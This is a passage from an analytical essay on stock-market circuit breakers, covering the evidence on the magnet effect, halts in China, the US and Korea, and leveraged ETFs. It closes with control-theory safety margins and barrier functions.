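| 3 percent | 0.3% | 4.6% | 4.3 |
| 1 percent | 31.7% | 50.5% | 18.8 |
| 0.5 percent | 61.7% | 73.9% | 12.2 |
| 0.1 percent | 92.0% | 94.7% | 2.7 |

Even at normal volatility, the chance of a halt rises from almost nothing to 92 percent as the price nears the threshold. The magnet effect is only the difference in the last column, which is largest at a middling distance and nearly disappears at the threshold, where a halt is almost certain. Chen and colleagues found the same rise and fall in their model. They warn that regulators who choose a threshold using price records from before the breaker existed will underestimate how often it will stop the market, because those records reflect the lower volatility, and may set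 it too tight.

Whether the breaker seems to work also depends on what is measured. In the draft model, a tighter breaker reduces the typical daily range, which is the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices, and makes very large ranges rarer. It also makes mid-sized ranges more common and can increase volatility within the day. A regulator who looked only at the daily range could conclude that the market had become calmer.

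In the 2017 draft, the breaker makes investors worse off because it stops them from sharing risk. In the published article, it can raise or lower overall welfare. When investors trade because they differ in how much risk they can bear, a halt blocks trades that would help both sides. But investors who trade on irrational beliefs tend to lose money, and a halt can protect them by making them borrow less.

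Two features of the model exaggerate the danger of a typical American halt. Its market stays closed for the rest of the day instead of 15 minutes. The draft also assumes a market that otherwise works perfectly, which leaves out the confusion that Greenwald and Stein want a halt to relieve. Chen and colleagues made this assumption to measure the harm a halt does before considering its benefits.

They also looked for the effect in E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020, according to *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey's article from MIT's business school. They measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold. As that distance shrank, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading volume rose, and large falls became more likely relative to large rises. An advantage of this method is that it does not depend on the few days when a halt took place. Its weakness is that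 the market can only be near a threshold after a large fall, when markets tend to be volatile even without a breaker.

### China's four trading days with a circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide breaker on 1 January 2016. The CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, had fallen 45 percent between June and August 2015. Under the new rule, a 5 percent move in the index in either direction stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move closed the market for the day.

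On 4 January, the first trading day, the index was down 5 percent at 1:12 p.m., which halted trading. Less than seven minutes after trading resumed, it was down 7 percent. On 7 January it reached the 5 percent threshold at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the opening, and the 7 percent threshold at 9:58. The halt took up 15 of those 16 minutes, so the further fall took only about a minute of trading. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day.

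The timing makes a magnet effect plausible, but investors may have had other reasons to sell. Jian and colleagues write that there was no major economic news in those four days, but they did not test this claim, and it is doubtful. A survey published on 4 January showed Chinese manufacturing shrinking, and on 7 January the central bank set a weaker official exchange rate for the yuan. A six-month ban on share sales by large shareholders was also due to expire on 8 January.

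Jian and colleagues examined minute-by-minute trading records of CSI 300 futures. Even when the index was very near the threshold, the price fell in only about half of the minutes. That share would have risen as the index came closer if sellers had been pushing the price steadily toward the threshold, but it did not. Ordinary volatility did not rise significantly either, though sudden jumps became more likely. With each percentage point closer to the threshold, the chance of a jump in the next minute grew by about 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 1.6 percent.

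Trading volume also rose near the threshold, while the number of contracts on offer at the best prices stayed about the same. This fits Subrahmanyam's account, in which people who want to trade do so sooner, but fits less well with the idea that market makers withdrew. Jian and colleagues note that Goldstein and Kavajecz's earlier study of the NYSE in October 1997 found both more demand for immediate trades and fewer orders waiting to meet it.

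The Chinese evidence rests on only ten jumps, recorded over 624 minutes under the rule. The futures market was also thin, with an average of fewer than four contracts waiting at the best bid and offer combined, so a small burst of selling could move the price sharply.

To separate the breaker's effect from that of a falling market, Jian and colleagues repeated the analysis for five trading days in June 2015, before China had a breaker. The index fell more than 5 percent on two of those days. They measured the distance to an imaginary 5 percent threshold and found no statistically significant link with jumps. But the estimate for CSI 300 futures had the same sign as in January and was a little under half as large. For futures on 50 large Shanghai companies, the estimate was larger in June than in January, though neither was significant. A third contract supports the magnet effect more clearly,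 with a strong link in January and almost none in June. A significant result in only one period does not prove that the periods differ, and Jian and colleagues did not test the difference directly.

They also left out all trading after each day's first halt, because the halt itself could have distorted it. This is reasonable for their purpose, but their results therefore do not cover the falls from 5 to 7 percent that made the Chinese breaker notorious.

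*Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) models a market in which many investors may suddenly need cash at the same time, either now or later. Some who don't need it yet sell early to get ahead of the others. This explanation for early selling doesn't depend on fear of being locked in by a halt. The early sales are wasteful if the later need never arises, so a breaker that stops them can help, but the exchange can't distinguish them from sales by people who need cash now.

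A tight breaker can also encourage early selling, because it limits how much an investor can lose by selling too soon. If the breaker stops the market after a further 2 percent fall, an investor who sells early and turns out not to need the cash loses roughly 2 percent at most, which may seem worth it to avoid a much larger fall later. Bongaerts and colleagues find that this incentive becomes excessive when a later rush for cash is unlikely but possible, and they think this fits the Chinese case. When the chance of a rush is moderately high, they find that a tight breaker is better. The model therefore gives no general reason to prefer wide thresholds, and a regulator using it has to estimate how likely a rush is.

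### Halts that traders did not rush to beat

The largest body of evidence against the magnet effect comes from Europe. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, studied 3,271 volatility interruptions, or brief halts in single shares, on two major venues. As the price approached the threshold, trading and volatility gradually declined, and falling prices even began to turn back. If traders had been hurrying to beat the interruptions, they should have traded more, and more aggressively.

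Clapham found the same slowdown whether or not the venue disclosed its price limits. Traders can't hurry to beat a threshold they don't know, so if visible thresholds attracted prices strongly, the results for disclosed and hidden limits should have differed. The similarity also suggests that the slowdown had little to do with the threshold, since traders would hardly become cautious about a limit they couldn't see. More likely, many of these price moves were already losing momentum.

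The main evidence for the United States comes from the four halts of March 2020, which took place on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, according to the NYSE. The World Federation of Exchanges reports in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* that traders tended to become less aggressive just before these halts and that selling pressure eased afterwards. The federation represents exchanges, which run the circuit breakers, so it has an interest in the result.

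Its researchers compared the smallest companies in the S&P 500 with companies just outside the index and found no significant difference in the effects of the halts. Because the halts stopped trading in both groups, this comparison can show whether index membership matters but not what the halts did.

Kodres read the same events differently in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, a note for MIT's Golub Center written soon after the halts. She observed that prices fell steeply and seemed to accelerate toward the threshold, and concluded that the magnet effect was "in play". She also cautioned that it was difficult to know what would have happened without the breakers. This caution is important because a halt at the end of a steep fall will follow an accelerating price even if nobody is thinking about the breaker.

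Price movements after the halts help somewhat in judging between the two readings. If fear of a halt had pushed prices below what investors thought the shares were worth, prices should have recovered once trading resumed. Kodres quotes the NYSE as observing that on three of the four days the market settled near the 7 percent level for most of the rest of the day. On 16 March it later fell almost twice as far. This counts against a large magnet effect, although fresh bad news about the pandemic could have hidden a recovery. Chen reached a similar view of March 2020, even though his own model predicts a magnet effect. He told Vereckey that the market showed no obvious signs of malfunctioning as the index approached the threshold, and that it would probably have been fine without the halts.

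Three of the four halts came at or near the opening, so traders had little time to rush their trades in the stock market. They could have rushed earlier, in overnight trading of index futures, which Kodres notes had their own price limits of 5 percent up or down. A study of only the share trades in the minutes before a halt would miss any overnight rush.

Greenwald and Stein's argument also has some support. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that volatility and the gap between bids and offers were higher immediately after the March 2020 halts, but that trading volume rose and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. Those purchases fit the idea that the pause gave hesitant buyers time to decide, though some buyers may just have been attracted by low prices.

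More recently, Winkelmann and Yao (2026), in *Breaking news*, did find that prices overshoot. They examined halts in the E-mini that began immediately after the release of economic data. Using other observable factors, they estimated how far each release should have moved the price, and found that it usually moved further. Traders have almost no time to watch the price approach the threshold before such a halt, so the overshooting is not evidence of the slow build-up that Subrahmanyam described. It may come from traders who know when the data will appear and plan for a halt, or from the halt interfering with the market's response. Winkelmann and Yao argue that simple, public halt rules can prevent the market from pricing news at once and give traders bad incentives.

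### Why the results differ

Traders stand to lose more from being stuck in some markets than in others. A European volatility interruption ends in an auction within minutes, so a seller risks little by waiting. In China, anyone still holding shares after the first halt could expect to be locked in until the next day if the index fell another 2 percent of its previous close. In the earlier example, reducing the loss from being stuck was enough to remove any reason to rush, so the results for Europe and China could both be right.

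The distance between thresholds also matters after the first halt. China's second threshold was 2 percentage points below its first, while the second American threshold is 6 points below the first. Suppose a turbulent market typically moves 2 percent an hour. Calculated as in the table, the chance of reaching the second threshold within an hour of trading is about 32 percent under the Chinese rule and 0.3 percent under the American one, so an investor has much more reason to worry about a second halt under the Chinese rule. Chen told Vereckey that China, as the more volatile market, should have had the wider thresholds.

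But these differences in design don't explain everything. Many exchanges have daily price limits, which can keep a seller waiting much longer than a European interruption, and studies of them also disagree. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) describes a study of 345 Taiwanese shares in 1998 and 1999 that found prices accelerating toward the upper limit, but only weak evidence of acceleration toward the lower one. If panic were the main cause, the acceleration should have been stronger toward the lower limit. The paper also cites a magnet effect in Korea and the reverse in US Treasury bond futures, where prices near a limit tended to turn back.

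*The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that on days when a stock hit its limit, 20 to 40 percent of the trades before the hit met the paper's definition of trades that investors had brought forward against their own interest. These trades made up a larger percentage of the volume, and they made further movement toward the limit more likely. Yet the effect named in the paper's title is cooling off, which suggests that some traders can hurry, as Subrahmanyam predicted, while others slow down enough to outweigh them.

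Averages can hide a similar split between kinds of trader. Gillet, Ligot and Veryzhenko (2024), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality in High Frequency Markets*, found that slower traders used halts to dampen price moves, while high-frequency traders stopped acting as market makers and traded aggressively with the trend. A market's response to a halt may therefore change with its mix of traders, even if the rule stays the same. However, Clapham's result held at different levels of high-frequency trading.

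The hardest problem is that nobody can observe the same market on the same day without the breaker. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, point to scarce data and weak methods, and warn that these damage the research's credibility, particularly with regulators. Korea's repeated halts in 2026 add cases but do not provide this comparison. For single shares, an exchange could create one by randomly assigning similar shares either a 5 percent or a 10 percent limit. If both groups fell by 4.5 percent, only the shares with the 5 percent limit would be close to a halt, and any difference in later trading would be evidence of the limit's effect. A market-wide breaker does not allow this experiment, because it stops all shares at the same time.

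## Where the pressure goes when trading stops

A trader who wanted to sell before a halt usually still wants to sell during it. The halt stops trading on the exchange, but the trader still has debts and needs cash, and related markets may stay open. An invariance guarantee depends on the safe set covering everything that matters, but a halt can freeze a share's price while investors' losses grow.

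### What continues during a halt

Some of the pressure stays in the halted share as waiting orders. In Mizuta and Yagi's simulation, a buildup of unfilled sell orders hindered the price's recovery. Waiting does no harm if the pause attracts enough buyers to match the sellers, but if it attracts mostly sellers, the share reopens at a lower price.

A halt also interrupts hedging. A dealer who has sold put options, which let their buyers sell a share at a fixed price, loses money when the share falls. The dealer offsets this by selling borrowed shares, a few more each time the price drops. Suppose the hedge requires another 2,000 shares for every dollar of decline. If the share falls from $50 to $45 in one-dollar steps and the dealer adjusts after each, the hedge is too small by an average of 1,000 shares during each step, and the dealer loses about $1,000 a step, or $5,000 in all. If the exchange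 halts the share at $50 and it reopens at $45, the dealer can't adjust on the way down. The hedge is then too small by an average of 5,000 shares over a $5 move, and the dealer loses about $25,000.

Instead of waiting for trading to resume, the dealer might sell index futures or shares of a similar company. These usually move with the halted share, so selling them provides a rough hedge. This protects the dealer but lowers the prices of assets unrelated to the original news. An exchange that monitored only the halted share would miss these price drops.

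### Evidence from daily price limits

Most of the research on these effects concerns daily price limits, which bind much more often than market-wide halts. Kenneth Kim and Ghon Rhee tested three criticisms of such limits in the *Journal of Finance* in 1997. The first, volatility spillover, is that a limit makes prices more volatile on the following days. The second, delayed price discovery, is that a limit keeps the price from reaching the level at which buyers and sellers agree, so the price keeps moving in the same direction afterwards. The third, trading interference, is that investors who could not trade at the limit will trade later.

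Kim and Rhee found evidence against daily price limits in a study of shares on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 1989 to 1992. They compared shares that hit their daily limit with shares that moved at least 90 percent of the way to it without hitting it. The shares that hit the limit stayed volatile for longer, and their prices were more likely to keep moving in the same direction. Trading in them also rose the next day, while trading in the comparison group fell.

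The comparison has a weakness, because the shares that hit the limit had probably received bigger news. They may have had much further to move, while shares that stopped 90 percent of the way to the limit had often finished moving.

A limit can also produce all three effects and still make trading calmer. Suppose bad news lowers a share's value from 100 yen to 86. Without a limit, the price falls 14 percent on the first day and stays there. With a 10 percent limit, it falls to 90 on the first day and then another 4.4 percent to 86 on the second. The second day is now more volatile, the price has continued in the same direction, and some trades have moved to the second day. Yet the largest daily fall is smaller, and the sum of the squared daily percentage moves, a common measure of volatility, drops from 196 to about 120. In this example, the limit appears to raise volatility only if the first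 day is left out of the measurement.

Later studies disagree. In 2013, Kim himself, with Haixiao Liu and Jimmy Yang, reached the opposite conclusion from Chinese data that include years without a daily limit. They found that limits helped price discovery and reduced temporary volatility. But a 2019 paper by Ting Chen, Zhenyu Gao and colleagues, based on account records from Shenzhen, found that large investors bought shares on the day the price hit the upper limit and sold them the next day. Prices tended to reverse in the longer run after such purchases. A price that keeps rising after a limit may therefore reflect speculators exploiting the limit, as well as news the market has yet to absorb.

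Short pauses seem to work differently from daily limits. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, studied the first years of the American price bands and found that after a five-minute pause, prices returned to within the pre-pause bands. If the pauses had only delayed price discovery, we would expect prices to stay outside those bands. Many of the pauses seem to have interrupted moves caused by a momentary lack of orders.

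Moise and Flaherty's study also contains evidence that the bands interfered with trading. In less than four months, securities outside the large-company tier entered more than two million straddle states, in which the best bid or offer is outside the band. More than 4,000 of these lasted over half an hour. Moise and Flaherty found no overall reduction in cancelled trades, which they used as a proxy for clearly mistaken ones, compared with the simpler single-stock halts that preceded the bands.

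### 24 August 2015

These studies follow each share separately, but a halt in one security can also distort the price of another. The largest American example came on Monday 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that before the 9:30 opening, the S&P 500 fund SPY was more than 5 percent below Friday's close, and E-mini futures had fallen to their 5 percent limit. E-mini trading then paused from 9:25 until the opening, so traders could not use the futures to hedge during those five minutes.

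Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which summarizes the SEC staff's note, reported that SPY was down 7.8 percent by 9:35, had recovered past its opening price by 9:40, and closed 4.2 percent down. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) reported that 19 percent of ETFs fell by at least 20 percent, and quoted an adviser whose stop-loss orders, set to sell after a 15 percent fall, executed at about twice that loss.

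The price bands triggered 1,278 trading halts that day, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products (mostly ETFs) and 220 in other securities. The affected products halted about three times each on average, while 80 percent of exchange-traded products did not halt. An executive at Bats, an exchange operator, gave a higher total of 1,529 halts (Markets Media, 2016).

#### How arbitrage failed

Arbitrage between an ETF and its holdings needs reliable prices for both, and on 24 August many of the holdings had none. The NYSE opened some shares partly by hand, and by 9:35 it had opened trading in only 38 percent of the S&P 500 companies listed there. Shares that had not opened there still traded on other venues, but without the opening price that traders usually rely on. According to Global X, an ETF issuer, the firms that normally do this arbitrage were largely "flying blind", so many market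 makers widened the gap between their bids and offers or withdrew their bids.

Missing prices can explain a small gap between a fund's price and the value of its holdings, but probably not a very large one. Suppose a fund's holdings were worth $100 at their last prices and the fund trades at $80. A firm buys the fund and sells the holdings that are trading, for $70. The remaining holdings, last worth $30, have not opened. The firm loses money only if they turn out to be worth less than $10, a fall of two-thirds. Even a cautious firm should be willing to take that bet, unless it doubts that it can complete the trades.

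The firm had reason for such doubts because a pause in trading the fund could leave it unable to resell its shares, and fast-moving prices could change between the purchase and the sale. The firm might also worry, as many did in May 2010, that exchanges would cancel one side of the trade.

The pattern of halts also suggests that late openings were only part of the problem. *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) points out that QQQ, which holds only Nasdaq-listed shares, had as large a discount as IVV, one of the big S&P 500 funds, even though all Nasdaq shares had opened on time. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) reports that IVV also did much worse than SPY and VOO, which hold the same shares but followed the futures fairly closely. IVV halted twice, and between the halts its bid-offer spread reached more than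 250 times its usual size. Since all three funds faced the same missing prices, something about trading in IVV itself must explain the difference.

Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the ETF halts to a surge in trading volume combined with a pullback by the usual liquidity providers. Halts were more likely in funds that closely followed the S&P 500 and less likely in those with high turnover relative to their size. Sellers who wanted to reduce their exposure to the whole market may have sold whatever fund they held, and some funds had too few regular traders to absorb the selling.

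Each ETF pause also stopped trading in options on that fund. Even outside the pauses, those options spent more time without firm bids and offers than options on funds that had not paused. An investor in a paused fund could therefore be unable to hedge with its options both during the pause and around it.

#### A missing market-wide halt

The late openings also kept the market-wide breaker from triggering. Its first threshold is a 7 percent fall in the official S&P 500 index, which used only prices from each share's home exchange. If a share had not opened there, the index used Friday's closing price. The index therefore fell only 5.2 percent, while SPY's holdings fell 8 percent when valued at the latest trades on any venue.

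For example, if a third of the index by value has not opened and every share has lost 8 percent, the index shows a fall of only 5.3 percent. This measurement error is hard to catch in testing because it is largest on chaotic mornings, when the breaker is most likely to be needed.

A market-wide halt might not have helped. If trading had stopped at 9:35, it would have resumed at 9:50 at the earliest, ten minutes after SPY regained its opening price. But the halt would have given investors time to notice that many funds were trading far below the value of their holdings.

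#### Halts on the way up

Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015), writing for the fund manager BlackRock, counted 773 halts after prices rose to the upper band and 505 after they fell to the lower one. So about 60 percent of the halts interrupted a rise, often while funds were recovering from prices that were plainly too low. FA Magazine reported that SEC staff found that narrow limits on reopening prices at NYSE Arca, which listed most ETFs, had slowed the recovery.

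Suppose a fund whose holdings are worth $100 pauses after trading at $70. If the reopening auction can set a price at most 10 percent above the last trade, the fund reopens at $77 or less. A 10 percent price band then stops the rise at $84.70, and a second pause begins. The next auction can reach $93.17, and the price can climb to $100 only after that. Even if every trader agrees from the start that the fund is worth $100, the two pauses take at least ten minutes, and anyone who has to sell before the price recovers gets less than $100.

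ICI, the trade association of American fund companies, argued that the halts had worked and that the uncoordinated reopenings had caused the trouble. Fund companies have an interest in blaming the exchanges, but the 773 upward halts support ICI's argument. An exchange needs a reopening rule that works even when the last price is badly wrong.

#### What the exchanges changed

The first change concerned shares that don't trade at the opening. Until April 2016, the bands for such a share used the midpoint between the first bid and offer. If nervous traders bid $10 and asked $90 for a share worth $80, the midpoint was $50, and the band blocked trades at $80. FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves "Limit Up-Limit Down" Plan Amendment to Prevent Trading Pauses* reports that the bands now use the previous close instead.

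The second change concerned reopening. Previously, if a share's home exchange could not reopen it within ten minutes, other exchanges could start trading it without an auction. According to the Federal Register, the amendment that the SEC approved in January 2017 continues the pause until the home exchange has reopened the share. NYSE's *ETF Fact Sheet Amendment 12* adds that the other exchanges must also wait to receive new price bands.

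The exchanges also agreed on a common reopening procedure. If an auction attracts more buyers than it can match within the permitted range, the exchange extends the pause and raises the top of the range but not the bottom. The SEC accepted that widening the range only in the direction of the unmatched orders would help prices return to normal levels. In the example, trading in the fund could now stay paused until the range included $100, then reopen there. The reopening price is more likely to be right, but investors may have to wait longer to trade.

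### Korea's halts in 2026

The American changes made it easier to re-establish a price for a halted security. Korea's problem in 2026 was repeated halts. Its market-wide breaker stops trading for 20 minutes when the KOSPI, the main Korean share index, falls more than 8 percent from the previous close. The Korea Times reported the year's ninth halt on 15 October (*Tech rout triggers trading halt for KOSPI stocks for 20 minutes*) and the tenth on 6 November (*Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off*, 2026).

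Other outlets counted eleven, and the difference may date from July. The news agency Yonhap, which supplied the lower count, numbered the 13 July halt the seventh and the 29 July halt the eighth, but Korea JoongAng Daily's *Policy failure is behind roller coaster market* describes another on 28 July.

A milder rule, the sidecar, suspends program trading for five minutes when futures on the KOSPI 200, an index of 200 large companies, rise or fall by at least 5 percent for one minute. The Korea Herald's *Sidecar triggers near 2008 record as rising leverage, forced selling amplify volatility* counted 20 sidecars in the first five months of 2026, 11 of them after rises. By late July there had been 42, compared with 26 in all of 2008, the previous record year. Sidecars halted program selling on 20 and 23 November, and The Korea Times' *KRX activates buy-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp rise* (2026)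 reported that one halted program buying on 24 November. EconoTimes' *KOSDAQ Sidecar Halts Program Trading as South Korean Shares Rally* (2026) described another on 4 December in the KOSDAQ, the market for smaller companies.

The 5 percent threshold had stopped identifying unusual days. In early June, the VKOSPI, a measure of the volatility that option prices imply, stood at about 75 percent a year. Dividing by the square root of the roughly 252 trading days in a year gives a typical daily move of 4.7 percent. If daily moves follow a bell curve, about 29 percent of days end up or down more than 5 percent. With the VKOSPI at 20, the typical daily move is 1.3 percent, and such a day should almost never happen. Real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, and option prices tend to overstate volatility, but the difference is large enough to remain after correcting for both.

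#### Borrowed money

Borrowing forced some of the selling. Investors' debts to their brokers peaked at more than 38 trillion won (about $25 billion) in early June. In May, brokers sold 794.6 billion won of shares, three times as much as in April, to recover unpaid loans or restore collateral.

Suppose an investor owns shares worth 10 million won and borrowed 6 million won to buy them, and the broker requires the shares to be worth at least 1.4 times the loan. The broker can sell the shares if they fall by more than 16 percent, to below 8.4 million won. A 20-minute halt postpones the sale but does not reduce the loan. The investor could use the time to find more cash, and if enough investors do so, the halt reduces the selling. Otherwise, brokers sell the same shares 20 minutes later.

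#### Do queued orders amplify the swings?

Korea JoongAng Daily argued in an editorial that orders pile up during a sidecar's five minutes and then flood the market, so the rule may amplify volatility. It added that the United States abandoned its version in 1999 and that Japan and Hong Kong don't have one. The argument is plausible, but the editorial offers no data on orders or prices after a sidecar. The record number of sidecars doesn't support it either, because a volatile market triggers more of them whether or not they cause harm.

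Researchers with the exchange's records could test this claim, because a sidecar requires the futures to stay beyond 5 percent for a full minute. They could compare cases in which the move lasted just over a minute with cases in which it lasted 50 or 55 seconds. Market conditions in the two groups should be similar except for the suspension. If prices moved more in the ten minutes after a sidecar than after a near miss, that would support the editorial's claim.

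Supporters and opponents of halts can both cite individual cases, so these cases do not settle whether halts help. International Business Times' *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker* reports that on 6 November the KOSPI opened about 2 percent down and had fallen 8 percent by 9:03, when trading stopped. It later fell slightly further, then recovered to close 6 percent down. On 28 July it closed 10.84 percent down despite a halt at 8 percent.

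### Funds that must sell after a fall

On 27 May, the Korean exchange listed 16 funds and similar products, each tied to one chipmaker, either Samsung Electronics or SK hynix. Some aim to return twice the share's daily move, and others aim to return twice that move in the opposite direction. The two companies made up more than half of the KOSPI, so trading in their shares could move the whole index.

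To keep its promised multiple, such a fund has to adjust its exposure, the value of the shares that it owns or bets against, every day. Let A be its assets, L its multiple and r the share's return that day. The fund starts with exposure of L·A, which the share's move changes to L·A(1 + r). Its assets change to A(1 + L·r), so tomorrow it needs exposure of L·A(1 + L·r). The difference is the amount it must trade:

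A·L(L − 1)·r

The table shows this calculation for two funds, each with assets of 1 trillion won, after the share falls 8 percent. Amounts are in billions of won, and negative exposure is a bet that the share will fall.

| | Fund with a multiple of 2 | Fund with a multiple of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure before the fall | 2,000 | −2,000 |
| Assets after the fall | 840 | 1,160 |
| Exposure after the fall, before trading | 1,840 | −1,840 |
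| Exposure needed for the next day | 1,680 | −2,320 |
| Required trade | Sell 160 | Sell 480 |

The two funds trade in the same direction rather than cancel out, even though one bets on a rise and the other on a fall. L(L − 1) is 2 for the first fund and 6 for the second, and because both values are positive, both funds sell after a fall and buy after a rise. After a fall, the first sells because it has lost money and can support less exposure, while the second sells because it has made money and must bet more. An ordinary fund, with a multiple of 1, does not need to trade because its L(L − 1) is 0.

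If the funds' own trades move the price, they create a feedback loop. Suppose every 100 billion won of selling lowers the share price by 0.25 percent. Together, the two funds must sell 80 billion won for each percentage point that the share falls, which lowers it by another 0.2 points. News that would otherwise cut the price by 8 percent therefore cuts it by 8/(1 − 0.2), or 10 percent. If the funds were five times as large, each fall would cause another of the same size, and the price would not settle. The 0.25 percent figure is invented, but the loop works like the one between the sell program and trading volume in the flash crash.

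The formula leaves out money that investors add or withdraw that day, so a fund's real trades can be much smaller or larger than the formula gives. If investors put 80 billion won into the first fund after the fall, the fund needs 160 billion won of extra exposure, which cancels its sale. Investors who take profits from the second fund also reduce its selling.

A late halt can leave such a fund with the wrong exposure. If the share does not reopen that day and the first fund can't use futures instead, it ends the day with 1,840 billion won of exposure on 840 billion won of assets, a multiple of 2.19. If the share fell a further 10 percent the next morning, the fund would lose 21.9 percent of its assets rather than 20 percent. The halt keeps the fund from adding to the selling but makes it riskier for its investors.

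#### Rules that predate the product

The Bank of Korea warned in July that these funds could amplify volatility (Lee, 2026, *BOK joins warnings over Samsung, SK hynix leveraged ETFs*). The timing is consistent with that warning, since sidecars rose from about four a month between January and May to about eleven a month in the following two months. But during the same weeks there was also fighting between the United States and Iran, and doubt about spending on artificial intelligence. Trading on the KOSPI had also halted twice in March, before the funds existed, so they can't have started the turbulence. Measuring their share of it would require data on the funds' daily trades and an estimate of how far those trades moved prices.

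The existing limits did not account for the funds. The Korea Exchange generally treats index arbitrage and simultaneous orders for a basket of shares as program trading, so a fund that adjusts its exposure to one company may be able to keep selling during a sidecar. The market-wide breaker stops it, but only after the index has fallen 8 percent, and the fund still has to make the same trade when the market reopens.

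A review of a new product could have raised these questions. *Rushed single-stock leveraged ETF rollout leaves questions of responsibility unanswered* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the review took 29 days, compared with an average of 62, because officials had already announced a timetable. The newspaper rightly adds that a short review is not necessarily poor.

Customers of ten large brokers had lost 6.31 trillion won on the products by 14 August, of which only 2.32 trillion was realized through sales (The Korea Times, *Single-stock leveraged ETFs reignite turf war between financial regulators*, 2026). In late July, the authorities raised the minimum deposit for investors from 10 million to 30 million won (The Korea Times, *FSC chief says launch of single-stock leveraged ETFs reflected various views*, 2026). They also required training and temporarily banned new listings (The Business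 Times, *South Korean investors suffer US$1.7 billion losses from leveraged ETFs*). The higher deposits and the listing ban limit A in the formula. Lowering the permitted multiple would do more per won invested, since cutting it from 2 to 1.5 reduces L(L − 1) from 2 to 0.75.

### When news drives the fall

Defenders of halts can reply that most of this evidence assumes the price should not have fallen. As with the halts of March 2020, a further fall does not mean the halt failed if investors have good reason to sell. Trading in related assets may then help buyers and sellers estimate a fair price for the reopening.

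News reports gave a cause for each of Korea's recent halts. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) linked the 13 July halt to new American and Iranian strikes. The ninth halt followed higher-than-expected American inflation, and the tenth followed the American midterm elections, which raised doubts about data center construction. These explanations are weak evidence because a journalist can find bad news on almost any day when prices fall. Still, news of this kind could have caused large falls without any feedback.

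The defence is weaker when investors have borrowed or hold leveraged funds, because a fall that begins with news then leads to forced selling. In May 2010, a five-second pause was enough for buy orders to return to the E-mini. But investors still owe their margin loans after a pause, and the amount a leveraged fund must trade depends on how far the share has fallen, regardless of how long the market has been closed.

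A halt could still help by giving buyers time to prepare for those sales. The formula makes a leveraged fund's trades fairly predictable, so an exchange could publish an estimate of them during the halt. Buyers may be more willing to buy if they know that 640 billion won of selling is coming from funds, and not from people with worse news. But other traders could use the same estimate to sell first and buy back from the funds at a lower price.

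## Whether a safety margin can cover what the model leaves out

Engineers seldom know exactly how a car or aircraft will behave, so they usually leave a margin to keep it within its limits. The best defense of invariance guarantees is that a margin can cover whatever the model omits, provided the omitted part never exceeds some bound. A drone's designers don't need a model of every gust if they know how strong the wind can get. The same approach would work in a market only if there were also a bound on forced selling and on buyers withdrawing.

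### How a margin works

Let x again be the distance to a limit, and suppose the controller keeps to the basic barrier condition, so that in the model x falls no faster than αx. The real system also has a disturbance, which may change from moment to moment but never exceeds δ. Then

dx/dt ≥ −αx − δ

and the quantity e^(αt)(x + δ/α) can never decrease. A system that starts above −δ/α therefore stays above it. A steady drift came to rest at that point in the earlier example, and a varying disturbance of the same maximum size can't push the system any farther.

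Kolathaya and Ames call this property input-to-state safety in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018). A set has it if a slightly larger set is forward invariant, where how much larger depends on the size of the disturbance. In earlier work with barrier functions, small sensing errors had taken cars over the edges of narrow lanes, and delays had made flying robots collide. Engineers added safety buffers to prevent this but had no theory of how large to make them, so Kolathaya and Ames wanted a way to calculate the size.

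A robust barrier condition protects the original limit instead of a larger set. The designer adds a margin m and requires dx/dt ≥ −αx + m in the model. In the real system, dx/dt is then at least −αx + m − δ, which is nonnegative at x = 0 as long as δ ≤ m. With α = 1 and m = 0.15, a steady drift of 0.1 leaves the system at least 0.05 short of the limit, but a drift of 0.2 can take it 0.05 past. The drawback is that, without drift, the system can never settle closer to the limit than 0.15.

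Nanayakkara and colleagues combine the two ideas. Their condition keeps the original set invariant up to a threshold of error, and keeps a larger set invariant when the error exceeds that threshold. They tested it on a simulated robot in a corridor, told to follow a winding path that lay partly outside the corridor. A standard barrier controller broke the corridor limit with an error of only 0.1 in the measured state. With a large margin, the robot stayed near the middle of the corridor and did not follow the path.

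A designer needs to know the size of the error to work out what the controller guarantees, but not to build it. *Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) and *Disturbance Rejection Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Xiao and Zhang, 2025) also present designs that work without a known bound on the disturbance, though their proofs still assume that a bound exists.

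### Disturbances that grow with the breach

A crosswind does not strengthen because a drone has drifted off course. Kolathaya and Ames show how much depends on this with a system that follows

dx/dt = −x + x²u

and has to keep x at or below 2. Without any disturbance, the controller can leave u at zero, since x then shrinks by itself. Now add a constant disturbance of 1 to u and start at x = 2. The rate of change becomes x² − x, which is positive and grows with x. The state reaches 3 after about 0.29 units of time and infinity after 0.69. A constant disturbance below 0.5 would have let x shrink as before.

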